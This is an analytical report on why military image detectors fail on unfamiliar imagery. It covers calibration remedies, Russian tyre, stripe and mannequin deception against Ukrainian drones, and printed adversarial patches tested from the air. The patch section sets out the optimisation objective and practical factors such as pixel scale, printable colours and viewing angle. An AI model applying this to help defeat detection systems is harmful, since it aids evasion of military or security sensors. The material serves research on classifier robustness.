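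Every form of rescaling needs new labels. If the detector gave every flag 0.90 on two overhead data sets, but 90% of the flags were right in one and 25% in the other, a correction fitted on the oblique images would convert 0.90 into the same new score for both, so it would be wrong for at least one. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors in unfamiliar settings, likewise notes that temperature scaling assumes held-out images from the same distribution as those in use.

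Checking 100 overhead flags by hand would solve most of the problem. It would put the true rate at 25%, give or take about nine points, and the operators could relabel the scores to match. Relabeling would make the scores more accurate but would not increase the number of missiles in the queue.

Rescaling did better in early tests than one might expect from this argument. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) applied 80 distortions to ordinary photographs and compared several remedies. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error, though the error still grew as the distortions became stronger. For the two collections of photographs, each figure below is the level that the worst quarter of distortions reached or exceeded. The satellite and aerial figures are for the third grade of cloud, and their ensemble entries average the changes that Lehmann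 and colleagues list for each encoder.

| Test | ECE, no remedy | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), 2019 | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet), 2019 | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Satellite and aerial images, satellite-trained encoders, 2026 | 0.400 | 0.403 | about 0.36 |
| Satellite and aerial images, general encoders, 2026 | 0.241 | 0.251 | about 0.23 |

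The results probably differ because temperature scaling removes only the overconfidence present in the held-out images. The 2019 networks were presumably overconfident from the start, so the correction lowered all their scores, including those on distorted images. Most of the 2026 classifiers were already well calibrated on undegraded images, so there was little to correct. The individual results fit this explanation. Prithvi, an encoder with one of the larger errors on undegraded images, improved by 0.066 under cloud after rescaling. Swin-Tiny had a similar error but got worse by 0.069, probably because its scores had been too low and the correction raised them.

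### Asking several models

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task, whose scores the operators average. The models agree on familiar images but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, because they were never trained to give the same answer there. If five models score an odd shape at 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, the average is 0.50, and the flag moves down the queue.

Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles were the best remedy overall and that five models gave most of the benefit of larger sets. In the satellite tests the benefit was small, and for Prithvi the ensemble made calibration worse in the heaviest cloud. But those tests were a weak trial of ensembles, because Lehmann and colleagues trained five classifiers on top of the same fixed encoder, so all five received the same list of numbers for each picture. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten complete networks,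 whose outputs could differ more. It is not known whether ten complete detectors would do as well on overhead imagery. If all ten had learned from oblique pictures of one missile, they might well have relied on the same outline and made the same errors.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a classifier that computes a range of plausible answers for each picture. It roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on undegraded pictures, from 0.036 to 0.108. An army might accept that trade-off if it expected bad conditions most of the time.

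### Detecting unfamiliar images

Another approach checks whether the image resembles the training data instead of using the score. The software takes the detector's internal numbers for a new image, measures their distance from those of the nearest training images, and raises an alarm if the distance is unusually large.

The closest public counterpart to Simpson's test comes from US Navy and Air Force laboratories. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained models to name vehicles in simulated radar images taken from 13.5 to 16.5 degrees above the horizon. They set an alarm for unfamiliar images so that it would go off by mistake for about 1% of familiar ones. When they tested four of the models on real radar images taken from about 30 degrees, the alarm went off for 82 to 96% of the images, and the models were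 less accurate. A similar alarm might have flagged Simpson's overhead data, which came from a far steeper angle.

The same alarm also went off on images in which the models still identified the vehicles well. The researchers had added heavy noise to the training images, and when they removed it, the alarm rejected 48 to 92% of the clean versions. Among the four models, the one with the most alarms on the steep images was also the most accurate on them. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such alarms "cannot be used as a proxy measure for model performance". An alarm is a reason to check a sample by hand, because discarding everything that sets it off would also throw away good detections.

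This kind of alarm can also miss the change that matters. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) describes TARDIS, an alarm for unfamiliar satellite images. It groups new images with known ones by the numbers the model computes for them internally, labels groups with too few known images as unfamiliar, and trains a small classifier on those labels. It separated floods in the American Midwest from floods in Nepal almost perfectly. But when the researchers left highways out of the training data and then showed them to the model, the alarm rated a highway image as stranger than a familiar one only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A highway is a thin strip across otherwise ordinary land, and a new type of launcher parked in a familiar field might be just as hard to notice.

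Software could detect a change of viewing angle more simply, because satellites and drones normally record where the camera was pointing. It could withhold the score whenever the angle falls outside the range of the training images. Such a check needs no statistics, but it works only for changes that someone listed beforehand.

### The wrong training data

Simpson's own explanation suggests a different fix, training on overhead pictures as well, but it explains the detector's 25% accuracy better than its 90% confidence. The choice of model matters too, so the algorithm's designers share some of the blame. Under the third grade of cloud, calibration error ranged from 0.09 to 0.65 among encoders whose classifiers had learned from the same pictures, although the encoders' earlier training also differed.

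The missing pictures are hard to get, as Maven's developers also found. Defense One notes that a military may have many images from one viewpoint and very few from any other, and that Chinese and Russian missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) used generative AI to produce labelled aerial pictures of vehicles in new settings. Detectors trained with these pictures scored 4 to 23% higher on a standard measure of detection than those trained only on the original pictures, though the measure does not test calibration.

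Instead of labelling new images, some developers run the old detector on them and treat its most confident flags as correct labels for retraining. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* warns that this can amplify false positives when calibration has failed. On Simpson's overhead data, a rule that accepted every flag at 0.90 confidence would have added three false missiles to the training set for each real one.

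## Russian paint, tyres and decoys against Ukrainian drones

The US Air Force trained its missile detector on the wrong images by mistake. Since 2023 Russian forces have deliberately tried to cause the same kind of mismatch between training images and what a system sees, by changing how their equipment looks to Ukrainian missiles and drones. They have laid tyres on bombers, painted fake bombers on tarmac, covered trucks in black and white stripes and, in late 2026, put mannequins in roadside dugouts. Photographs and video show all of these measures, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often they fool a machine.

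Ukraine's weapons find their targets in different ways. A cruise missile may compare the view ahead with a picture stored before launch. A drone may carry a trained classifier, the part of a detector that names an object, which relies on whatever cues it learned in training. Or a pilot may watch the drone's video and steer by hand. Tyres or painted stripes that defeat one of these methods may not affect another.

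### Tyres on bombers and bombers on tarmac

Tyres appeared on the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers and strike aircraft around August 2023, according to Newdick (2026) in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. The War Zone, the defence news site he writes for, guessed at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse image-matching missiles.

Such a missile carries a reference picture of its target. As it approaches, its software slides that picture across the camera's view and computes a correlation at each position. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 where there is no resemblance, and the missile steers for the best match above some cut-off. If every cell of the picture is either light or dark, the formula is:

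r = (b − t × v) ÷ √(t(1 − t) × v(1 − v))

Here t is the share of light cells in the reference picture, v is the share in the camera's view, and b is the share of cells that are light in both.

Suppose a strip of ten cells across a parked bomber has six cells of pale wing and four of dark ground. When the bomber is uncovered, t, v and b are all 0.6 and r is 1. If tyres darken three of the wing cells, v and b fall to 0.3 and r falls to 0.53, so a missile with a cut-off of 0.7 would reject the aircraft. These numbers are invented and real seekers are more elaborate, but any method that compares the view with a stored picture has some version of this weakness.

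A new reference picture with the tyres in it would restore the match, but ground crews can probably rearrange tyres faster than Ukraine can photograph the aircraft again and load the new picture into its missiles. Tyres should also alter an infrared picture, because rubber warms and cools differently from aluminium. The War Zone's *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base’s Apron* (2023) suggests that the tyres were meant to confuse infrared sensors.

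The same report describes a satellite photograph of Engels air base, taken on 29 September 2023, that shows the flat silhouette of a Tu-95 bomber with a black cockpit on a parking stand. A second silhouette beside it looks half finished. Somebody had laid tyres across the finished fake to make it resemble the real bomber parked next to it.

A bomber painted on the ground might produce a false match when a missile's camera views it from directly above, but from a shallower angle it lacks a real bomber's tall fin and round fuselage. The War Zone expected the trick to fail against people planning strikes, because good commercial satellite photographs show the difference and SAR would show that the shape has no height. It could still work on low-resolution images.

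The nearest thing to official confirmation about the tyres came a year later from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), a transcript of a public event, she says that many computer-vision models struggle to recognise a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings. This only partly confirms The War Zone's guess, though Newdick treats it as confirmation. Moore called it a "classic unclassified example", mentioned neither Russia nor any missile, and gave no failure rate. She was also talking about trained models, which do not work by matching a stored picture. Her remark is decent evidence that tyres can disrupt a classifier, presumably by breaking up the outline of the wing, but not that they have ever saved a bomber.

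### The air-base strikes of June 2025

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones that took off from trucks parked far behind the front. Africk writes in *Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers avoided decoy aircraft* that the drones reached four of the bases, and that analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes identified 22 damaged or destroyed aircraft. Several of the bases had tyre-covered planes and simple decoys. The Russians had piled debris on some of the flat decoys, perhaps to make them show up better in radar images. Africk concludes that none of these measures drew the drones away from their targets.

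The deception clearly failed to protect the aircraft, but this is weak evidence about AI because Africk does not say whether pilots or software picked out the targets. The drones blew up on impact, so they must have transmitted the camera footage that Ukraine's security service later released. A pilot could therefore have been watching it, and tyres would not stop a pilot from recognising a bomber.

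The count of 22 also covers only hits on real aircraft, so it leaves out any drones that went for a decoy. It can't show whether tyres helped the planes that survived. Testing that would require comparing how often drones hit covered and uncovered aircraft at the same base. Some drones were used poorly even against real aircraft, since two of their targets were A-50 radar planes that were missing parts and could not fly missions.

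### Black and white trucks

In late May 2026, photographs began to circulate of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks covered in bold stripes, including the wheels and tyres. Newdick found two patterns, roughly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. Ukraine had been increasing its attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with an American-made drone called the Hornet. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reports that the Hornet is made of polystyrene and costs about $6,000. Its operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone dives at it.

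The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint that the British navy put on its ships from 1917. Submarine crews worked out a ship's speed and heading from cues such as the height of its mast and the angle of its bow, as the research analyst Lauren Kahn explains in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report. Dazzle made those cues hard to read, so it could work even when the crew saw the ship, but stripes on a truck help against a classifier only if they stop it from recognising the truck.

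White stripes might confuse a model by disturbing the cues it learned in training. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that these cues include colours, patterns, textures and gradients. A Russian truck in the training pictures is probably dark green, with dark round wheels and a visible edge between cab and cargo bed. The stripes replace the colour and add stronger edges across all of these parts.

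Whether that is enough depends on which cues the classifier uses. The invented detector that illustrated Maven's trouble in jungle and snow gave a weight of 0.5 to contrast with the ground, 0.2 to shadow and 0.3 to shape. Suppose its developers retrained it, and the weights became 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8:

| Truck on a road | Contrast | Shadow | Shape | Score with the old weights | Score with the new weights |
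|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Striped | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the cruder detector flags both trucks, because the contrast the stripes add offsets the shape they hide. The retrained detector would do better under trees and in snow, but it misses the striped truck. Nobody outside Ukraine's drone programme knows which of the two the Hornet's detector resembles, so outsiders can't reliably predict the effect of the paint.

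The effect on people is easier to predict. Newdick points out that the zebra-striped trucks are far more conspicuous than plain ones and that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The trucks share roads with civilian traffic, so the stripes also spare pilots from having to work out whether a truck is military.

So the paint makes sense mainly where software searches the video and the operator sees only what it flags, because the stripes attract the attention of an operator who watches the video himself. RFE/RL notes that the Hornet's design could let one operator oversee several drones. An operator with several video feeds has to rely much more on the flags.

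Sources disagree about which part of the attack the Russians want to disrupt. Newdick presumes it is the search. A Russian blogger quoted by Modern Ghana says the stripes are meant to confuse the Hornet in the last phase of its flight. The stripes seem less likely to work at that stage. Once the operator has chosen a truck, the drone only needs to keep tracking it, for example by matching each new video frame against a picture of the truck taken a moment earlier. That picture already includes the stripes, which probably make the truck easier to follow.

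Thermal cameras are a further problem for the paint. An ordinary camera records reflected sunlight, which black and white paint reflect very differently. A thermal camera records the heat the truck gives off, and a running engine is warm whatever colour the truck is painted. In strong sun the black stripes would heat up more than the white ones, so a faint pattern might show, but it would fade after dark. Newdick adds that infrared sensors at longer wavelengths are the least likely to have trouble. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both kinds of camera, and that the paint would offer very little protection if the thermal one does most of the detecting. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) was more cautious. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’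 camouflage* (2026) quotes him as saying that the protection depends on how the drone combines its cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage.

### Whether the stripes work

Experts who take the stripes seriously cite distribution shift. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution". De Cubber said that patterns missing from the drone's data would "certainly" affect its performance. He added that a military classifier may be easier to fool than a civilian one because its categories are narrow. Developers who train it on military buses don't want it to flag school buses, and paint can more easily take an object outside a narrow category.

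Some doubters are on the Russian side, including the blogger who described the stripes as an attempt to confuse drones. He thought they were unlikely to have any effect on modern AI, though he added that only combat would tell. His opinion carries a little extra weight because he would presumably like the paint to work. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, has the opposite interest. In United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), he promises that his troops will hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos". He may well be right, but the reason may be his pilots. People still fly most combat drones remotely, according to an article from The Economist that Infobae published in Spanish in July, so a hit on a striped truck is poor evidence that a classifier recognised it.

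No one appears to have published a test of an openly available detector on striped trucks or on aircraft covered with tyres. The closest results are for other textures. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) tested open detectors on images of a 3D car model textured to look like road or grass. It measured average precision, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. For six of the detectors, average precision fell by 0.06 to 0.24 with the road texture and by 0.22 to 0.48 with grass. Recall for one of the six, YOLOv3, fell from 0.80 to 0.48 with grass.

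This makes it plausible that an ordinary pattern can sometimes hide a vehicle from a detector, even if it wasn't computed to fool a particular model, as the patterns in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) were. But grass and road textures imitate the surroundings, while zebra stripes stand out from them, and the car was a computer rendering. Any effect of the stripes on Ukrainian drones is still only inferred from how classifiers work.

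A simple, direct test would be to photograph the same truck on the same road with and without stripes, in daylight and in infrared, and count how often several free object detectors miss it. The Russians could have done this before using the paint. The result would only suggest how the Hornet's software behaves, because that software was trained differently.

### Repainting and retraining

Humphreys thinks that the stripes may be more effective than many people realise, but that no single pattern will work for long. Ukraine can retrain its classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, and Russia can then change the paint and start again. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that develops military technology, told RFE/RL that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting. Brave1 says Ukraine is adapting faster, but it has released no figures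 and would be unlikely to admit that Ukraine was falling behind.

The outcome depends on two intervals. If Ukraine needs R days to retrain and Russia changes its paint every P days, the classifier meets unfamiliar trucks for this share of the time:

exposed share = R ÷ P, up to a maximum of 1

With 10 days to retrain and new paint every 30 days, the classifier is exposed a third of the time. To see what this does to recall, assume that the classifier catches 90% of trucks in familiar paint and 30% in new paint:

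| Days to retrain | Exposed, new paint every 30 days | Average recall | Exposed, new paint every 10 days | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 84% | 30% | 72% |
| 7 | 23% | 76% | 70% | 48% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 100% | 30% |
| 180 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 30% |

All of these numbers are assumptions, including the 30%, which nobody has measured. The bottom row is the case that worried Moore in 2024. She described models that get an update perhaps twice a year, and an enemy who switches from tyres to something else the day after the new version arrives. At the same event the moderator, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague who studies the war in Ukraine and says models there need to change every week because Russian tactics change that often.

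As a remedy, Moore proposed letting the people who use the models retrain them. In CSIS's transcript, she describes an experiment called Desert Sentry, for which about 100 vendors applied and Central Command chose five. Groups of users would work with the vendors' tools but could not speak to the vendors. The idea was that an analyst who noticed tyres on wings could label new images and start the retraining that day. She presented this as a hypothesis and said it might be wrong.

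The averages in the table can overstate how much cargo the defender detects, because Russia knows when it has changed the paint and can send its most important convoys in the following days. A supply officer who does so moves most of his cargo while recall is 30%, even if the monthly average is 70%.

Ukraine also has to notice the new paint before it can begin retraining, and the model gives no alert when it misses a truck. If noticing takes five days, the exposed share in the first example rises from a third to a half. In this case the delay was probably short, since pictures of the trucks soon spread widely on Russian social media. Collecting thousands of images takes longer while only a few trucks have stripes.

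Changing paint patterns also poses difficulties for Russia. Repainting trucks takes time, so old and new patterns are on the road together. Returning to an old pattern won't help if the Ukrainians kept images of it and still use them in training. The two patterns seen by 1 June may have been successive steps, as RFE/RL suggests, or two units may simply have chosen different patterns.

Ukraine's developers could also prepare for new paint patterns by digitally adding thousands of random ones to existing pictures of trucks and training the classifier on the results. This would push the classifier towards cues that paint can't change, such as the truck's proportions. If it worked, how often Russia repainted its trucks would hardly matter. Newdick notes that developers can train such software quickly in a simulated environment, but says it is unclear how hard it would be to cope with endless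 new patterns.

He also suggests training drones to look for the stripes. Marijan warned France 24 that a system trained too hard on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. This risk is serious when civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones. If 20 striped trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles use a road, a detector that detects 90% of the trucks and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian vehicles will flag 18 trucks and 20 civilian vehicles. Brave1 says that a human authorises every strike, and in this example the operator would have to reject more than half of the flagged vehicles.

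The Economist's article reports dazzle patterns on some Russian drones as well as trucks, presumably to make the drones harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. The magazine expects such tactics to spread as AI takes over more of the flying.

### Mannequins beside the road

In November 2026 the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ published a 12-second video of what it said were fake Russian positions along roads in occupied territory. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) describes pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and dummy machine guns, made to look like the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Other mannequins reportedly stand in small shelters and dugouts.

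Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* (2026) makes clear that the channel was guessing when it claimed the mannequins are there to fool AI. Russian troops used mannequins before they had much reason to worry about classifiers. In 2024 UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*, relaying a Telegraph report, described a row of them in a wood, probably meant for the human pilots of small attack drones. Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House said then that Russian soldiers often played dead when a drone appeared, and that mannequins could make pilots doubt whether they had the right target. Geekweek's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* suggests that the new mannequins may also be there to make a stretch of road look better defended than it is.

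A mannequin, like any decoy, works only if the classifier is good at recognising real targets. Stripes make a truck look less like the training images, whereas a dummy is given a uniform and helmet to match them as closely as possible. The operator may catch the mistake, but a motionless figure in a dugout could fool him too. If a road has 10 real posts and 30 fake ones that neither the software nor the operator can tell apart, three out of four Hornets, which cost $6,000 each, will hit dummies.

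UNN says there is no reliable data on whether the mannequins work. The evidence for decoys in general is somewhat better, though it comes from those who use them. According to Berliner Zeitung, a former Ukrainian air force commander said in 2024 that Russian missiles had hit fake Patriot launchers and fake aircraft. He did not say whether people or software had chosen those targets. Maurin (2026), who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, argues in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that armies should aim their deception at automated classifiers as well as at commanders. He calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

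Maurin expects a system trained on confirmed fakes to learn to label them. That may be harder with mannequins than with stripes, because the fake and the real thing look the same in an ordinary photograph. A thermal camera would help, since an unheated dummy is as cold as the dugout around it, although according to the 2024 report some fake equipment already imitates heat. Checking for movement would also help, but a classifier that learned to ignore motionless figures would also ignore a real machine-gunner waiting at his post.

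## Printed adversarial patterns tested from the air

The Russians who striped their trucks were presumably guessing at what would confuse a Ukrainian classifier. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can compute an adversarial patch instead. Such patches work very well in digital tests. Woo and Lee reduced a car detector's average precision from 0.56 to 0.06 by digitally pasting a patch onto car roofs in aerial photographs (*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, 2026).

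Printed patches have a much weaker record. In one outdoor test, they lowered a detector's scores by 25 to 80% from heights of 40 to 60 metres. In another, where a drone filmed mostly from about 120 metres, they had no effect in any frame.

### How software computes a patch

Software pastes a random pattern into photographs of the target and adjusts its colours step by step to lower the detector's score, averaged over many simulated views:

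P* = the P that minimises E[s(x, t(P))] + a × N(P) + b × V(P)

P is the pattern, P* is the finished patch, and x is a photograph. A random change t alters the pattern's size, angle or brightness, and s is the highest score the detector gives any object in the photograph once the changed pattern is added. E means the average over all the photographs and changes. N measures how far the pattern's colours are from those a printer can produce. V measures how abruptly neighbouring points in the pattern differ, which matters because a camera blurs very fine detail. The weights a and b set how much N and V count.

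Suppose pattern A lowers a car's score to 0.1 in one view but leaves it at 0.9 in three others, while pattern B lowers it to 0.4 in all four. A averages 0.7 and B averages 0.4, so the software selects B. With a cut-off of 0.5, B hides the car in every view, while A hides it in only one.

Averaging a patch over many vehicles and viewpoints makes it usable but much weaker. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested patches on 24 simulated overhead pictures of pickup trucks. They attacked a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a vehicle instead of drawing a box around it. When they computed a separate patch for each picture, the model missed the truck in all 24. A single averaged patch succeeded in 58% of the pictures, or 42% if it had to be printable and look like an ordinary cargo marking.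 An army can't know in advance which picture a drone will take, so it would have to use an averaged patch.

### The first outdoor test, and a second paper about it

Early studies of patches in aerial images tested them only digitally. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, were among the first to print patches and film them from above. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used open detector, to find cars, and computed the patches with full access to the detector. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the car's roof, and the other was a set of strips to lay on the ground around the car.

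The researchers filmed three cars, some from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres above a street, and some from a drone 60 metres above a car park. This gave 7,351 frames, about 5,800 of them with patches. The table shows how much of its original score the detector lost. The measures for the computer and outdoor tests differ slightly, but both compare scores with and without a patch.

| Patch | Score lost on the computer | Lost to a random pattern on the computer | Score lost after printing |
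|---|---|---|---|
| Roof sheet, street | 71% | 29% | 66–80% |
| Roof sheet, car park | 88% | 51% | 25–79% |
| Ground strips, street | 81% | 22% | 25–57% |

The roof sheet's results are impressive on the street but less so in the car park. In a digital test, a random pattern cut scores by 51% just by covering part of the roof, and the printed sheet cut them by less than that for two of the three cars in the car park. Du and colleagues report no outdoor test of a random sheet, so some of the outdoor effect may have come from the paper covering the roof rather than from the computed pattern.

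A lower score also doesn't always hide the car. If a car's score starts at 0.90 and falls by 25%, to about 0.68, a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 still flags it. A 66% fall lowers the score to about 0.31, and the car drops out of the queue.

Woo and Lee's paper repeats the results of the older outdoor test rather than adding a second one. They describe filming cars from the same two heights, but their table of results for printed patterns cites Du and colleagues, and all 11 values and both frame totals match. Their new results come from computer tests, again using YOLOv3, in which the roof sheet cut scores by 73% and the ground strips by 86%.

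They also measured average precision, which better indicates how many cars the detector would miss or misplace. A random pattern on the roof lowered it from 0.56 to 0.20, and the computed pattern lowered it to 0.06. By this measure, the random pattern did more than 70% as much damage as the computed one, although Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the computed patterns.

The strips did best on the computer and worst outdoors. The researchers' explanation is that the strips work by changing the car's surroundings, so they have to lie in exactly the right place. Outdoors, a small placement error or a change of viewpoint alters how the strips line up with the car, whereas a sheet on the roof moves with the car. This is plausible, but there are only two outdoor results for the strips, one for each of two cars, and they differ widely.

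### Model trucks instead of real ones

Shrestha and colleagues did most of their testing in simulation. They used 2,534 views of a box truck and two pickups from heights of 19 to 63 metres, and put a two-metre decal on each vehicle. They counted an attack as successful when a model detected the vehicle without the decal but missed it with the decal. They also tested an ordinary cargo marking of the same size, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of putting anything on the roof.

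The computed pattern was only slightly more effective against detectors than the ordinary marking. RetinaNet, the detector the attackers had full access to, lost about 5% of the vehicles with the computed pattern and 3% with the ordinary marking. Across the four detectors, the computed pattern increased the loss by at most 2.6 percentage points.

For the physical test, the researchers printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. They did not use a drone or any other aircraft. A model at one-twentieth scale, photographed from one-twentieth of the distance, fills as many pixels as the real vehicle would, but this method can't reproduce haze, a moving drone or the shine of full-size paintwork.

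Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to heights within the simulated range, and RetinaNet found the vehicle every time despite the decal. The highest success rate that is still compatible with no successes in n independent trials, at 95% confidence, is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 21 trials, this gives a limit of 13%. But the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and pictures from the same position are not really independent. Counting each position once raises the limit to 35%. Even the 13% limit does not rule out the paper's simulated rate of 12%, so the test can't show whether printing made the decal any weaker. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge this, and list the simulator's materials and lighting, the printer, and the use of models as possible causes of any gap between the simulated and printed results.

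They also cite two earlier studies as evidence of a gap. Woo and Lee's paper is weak support because its printed results come from Du and colleagues, whose patches lowered scores outdoors. The other study is much better evidence.

### A desert test in which nothing worked

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) is by Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, mostly researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute. They filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert and attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, another common detector. In computer tests, their larger patch reduced one version's average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.71, so the computed pattern clearly caused the drop.

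Researchers printed patches on sheets up to 1.2 metres square, fixed some to a Jeep and laid others along its route. They shot 22 videos from a drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres), and found no frame in which a patch worked.

To check for a mistake, Hartnett and colleagues photographed the printed sheets close up with a phone. The detector produced many false detections on them, as intended, so the sheets were sound. The patches also worked when pasted digitally into the desert pictures, so the desert background alone did not explain the failure. The researchers think the main cause was scale. In one computer example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely.

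The researchers could have tried a stronger attack. They computed all but one of the patches without the random changes of size and angle that are supposed to make a patch robust. The one patch computed with changes of size also failed. They also used a single desktop computer and detectors that did not closely match the desert. They suspect that patches would remain very hard to use even with far more resources, but they call this conjecture.

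### What survives from a drone or from orbit

Each pixel records the average light from a patch of ground. In sharp commercial satellite imagery, a pixel can cover 30 by 30 centimetres. If that patch has a chequerboard of five-centimetre squares, the pixel averages 18 black squares and 18 white ones, and the detector receives only grey. A pixel two centimetres wide would mostly fall inside one square, so the pattern would still appear in the image.

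The number of pixels on a target is its area divided by the area one pixel covers. A car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 metres covers 8.1 square metres. Each satellite pixel covers 0.09 square metres, so the car fills 90 pixels. From a low drone, each pixel covers 0.0004 square metres, so the car fills about 20,000. The table also shows the roof sheet that Du and colleagues used and the finest repeating pattern a camera can record, in which each repeat spans two pixels.

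| Width of ground per pixel | Pixels on a car | Pixels on the roof sheet | Finest repeating pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm (low drone) | about 20,000 | about 2,500 | 4 cm |
| 5.6 cm (simulated drone at 40 m) | about 2,600 | about 320 | 11 cm |
| 15 cm (aircraft) | 360 | 44 | 30 cm |
| 30 cm (satellite) | 90 | 11 | 60 cm |

Eleven pixels leave hardly any room for a pattern. Computer tests can easily hide this problem because software can paste a patch of any size into a satellite picture. The smaller patch that Hartnett and colleagues computed for satellite images was 160 pixels wide, which is 48 metres on the ground at 30 centimetres per pixel. The printed sheet was one-fortieth as wide, so from orbit it would have filled about four pixels by four.

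Patches against satellites therefore make more sense for large targets. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) designed patches to hide aircraft. An army could also use coarse blocks of colour that survive the averaging, but it would need sheets many metres across, and an analyst who opened the picture would probably notice them.

Even among drones, a small difference in height can greatly change how often a pattern works. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the decal defeated one segmentation model in 69% of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 metres, 18% from 30 to 40 metres and 4% above 50 metres. These heights don't apply to other cameras, because a drone with a longer lens records finer detail from the same height. This may partly explain why Du and colleagues still got results at 60 metres.

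### Ink, weather and viewing angle

Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the colours had lost 46% of their strength on average. A patch computed from the start using only colours the printer could produce did better than an unrestricted one against three of six segmentation models and worse against two of four detectors. The printer's limited colours are therefore a smaller obstacle than they seem, provided that the attacker measures them first.

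In simulation, weather moderately weakens the patches. When Du and colleagues added artificial snow, rain, fog and changes in sunlight to their test pictures, the computed patches lost about ten percentage points of their effect. Du and colleagues conclude that accounting for weather when computing a patch doesn't help. Woo and Lee conclude the same, but their figures are mixed. Patches computed with weather reduced the detector's scores less but lowered its average precision more in all six comparisons.

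Real dirt is harder to simulate. In the desert test, dust thrown up by the Jeep and sun glare on its bodywork changed the colours the camera recorded. None of these studies reports leaving a patch outside for weeks, as an army would have to.

Viewing angle affects a pattern's success more than lighting does. A flat sheet on a roof looks shorter as the camera moves away from the vertical, and at 60 degrees it appears half as long. Against the same segmentation model, the simulated decal succeeded in 29% of views within 10 degrees of vertical and in none beyond 60 degrees. Its success rate varied only between 11% and 17% from morning to evening. A roof patch also leaves the doors and wheels unchanged, and a drone approaching from the side can see them.

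Ink has little bearing on attacks on radar images, which have to change the radar echo instead of the colour.

### Detectors the attacker has not seen

An army that prints a patch will usually have to compute it on one model and hope that it works on another. How well patches transfer varies so much that an attacker could hardly rely on it. Du and colleagues note from earlier ground-level work that patches computed for YOLOv2 did poorly against Faster R-CNN, and vice versa, though both carried over well to a third type of detector. Patches for YOLOv2 also did poorly against its successor, YOLOv3. An ordinary upgrade might therefore make a patch ineffective without the defender knowing.

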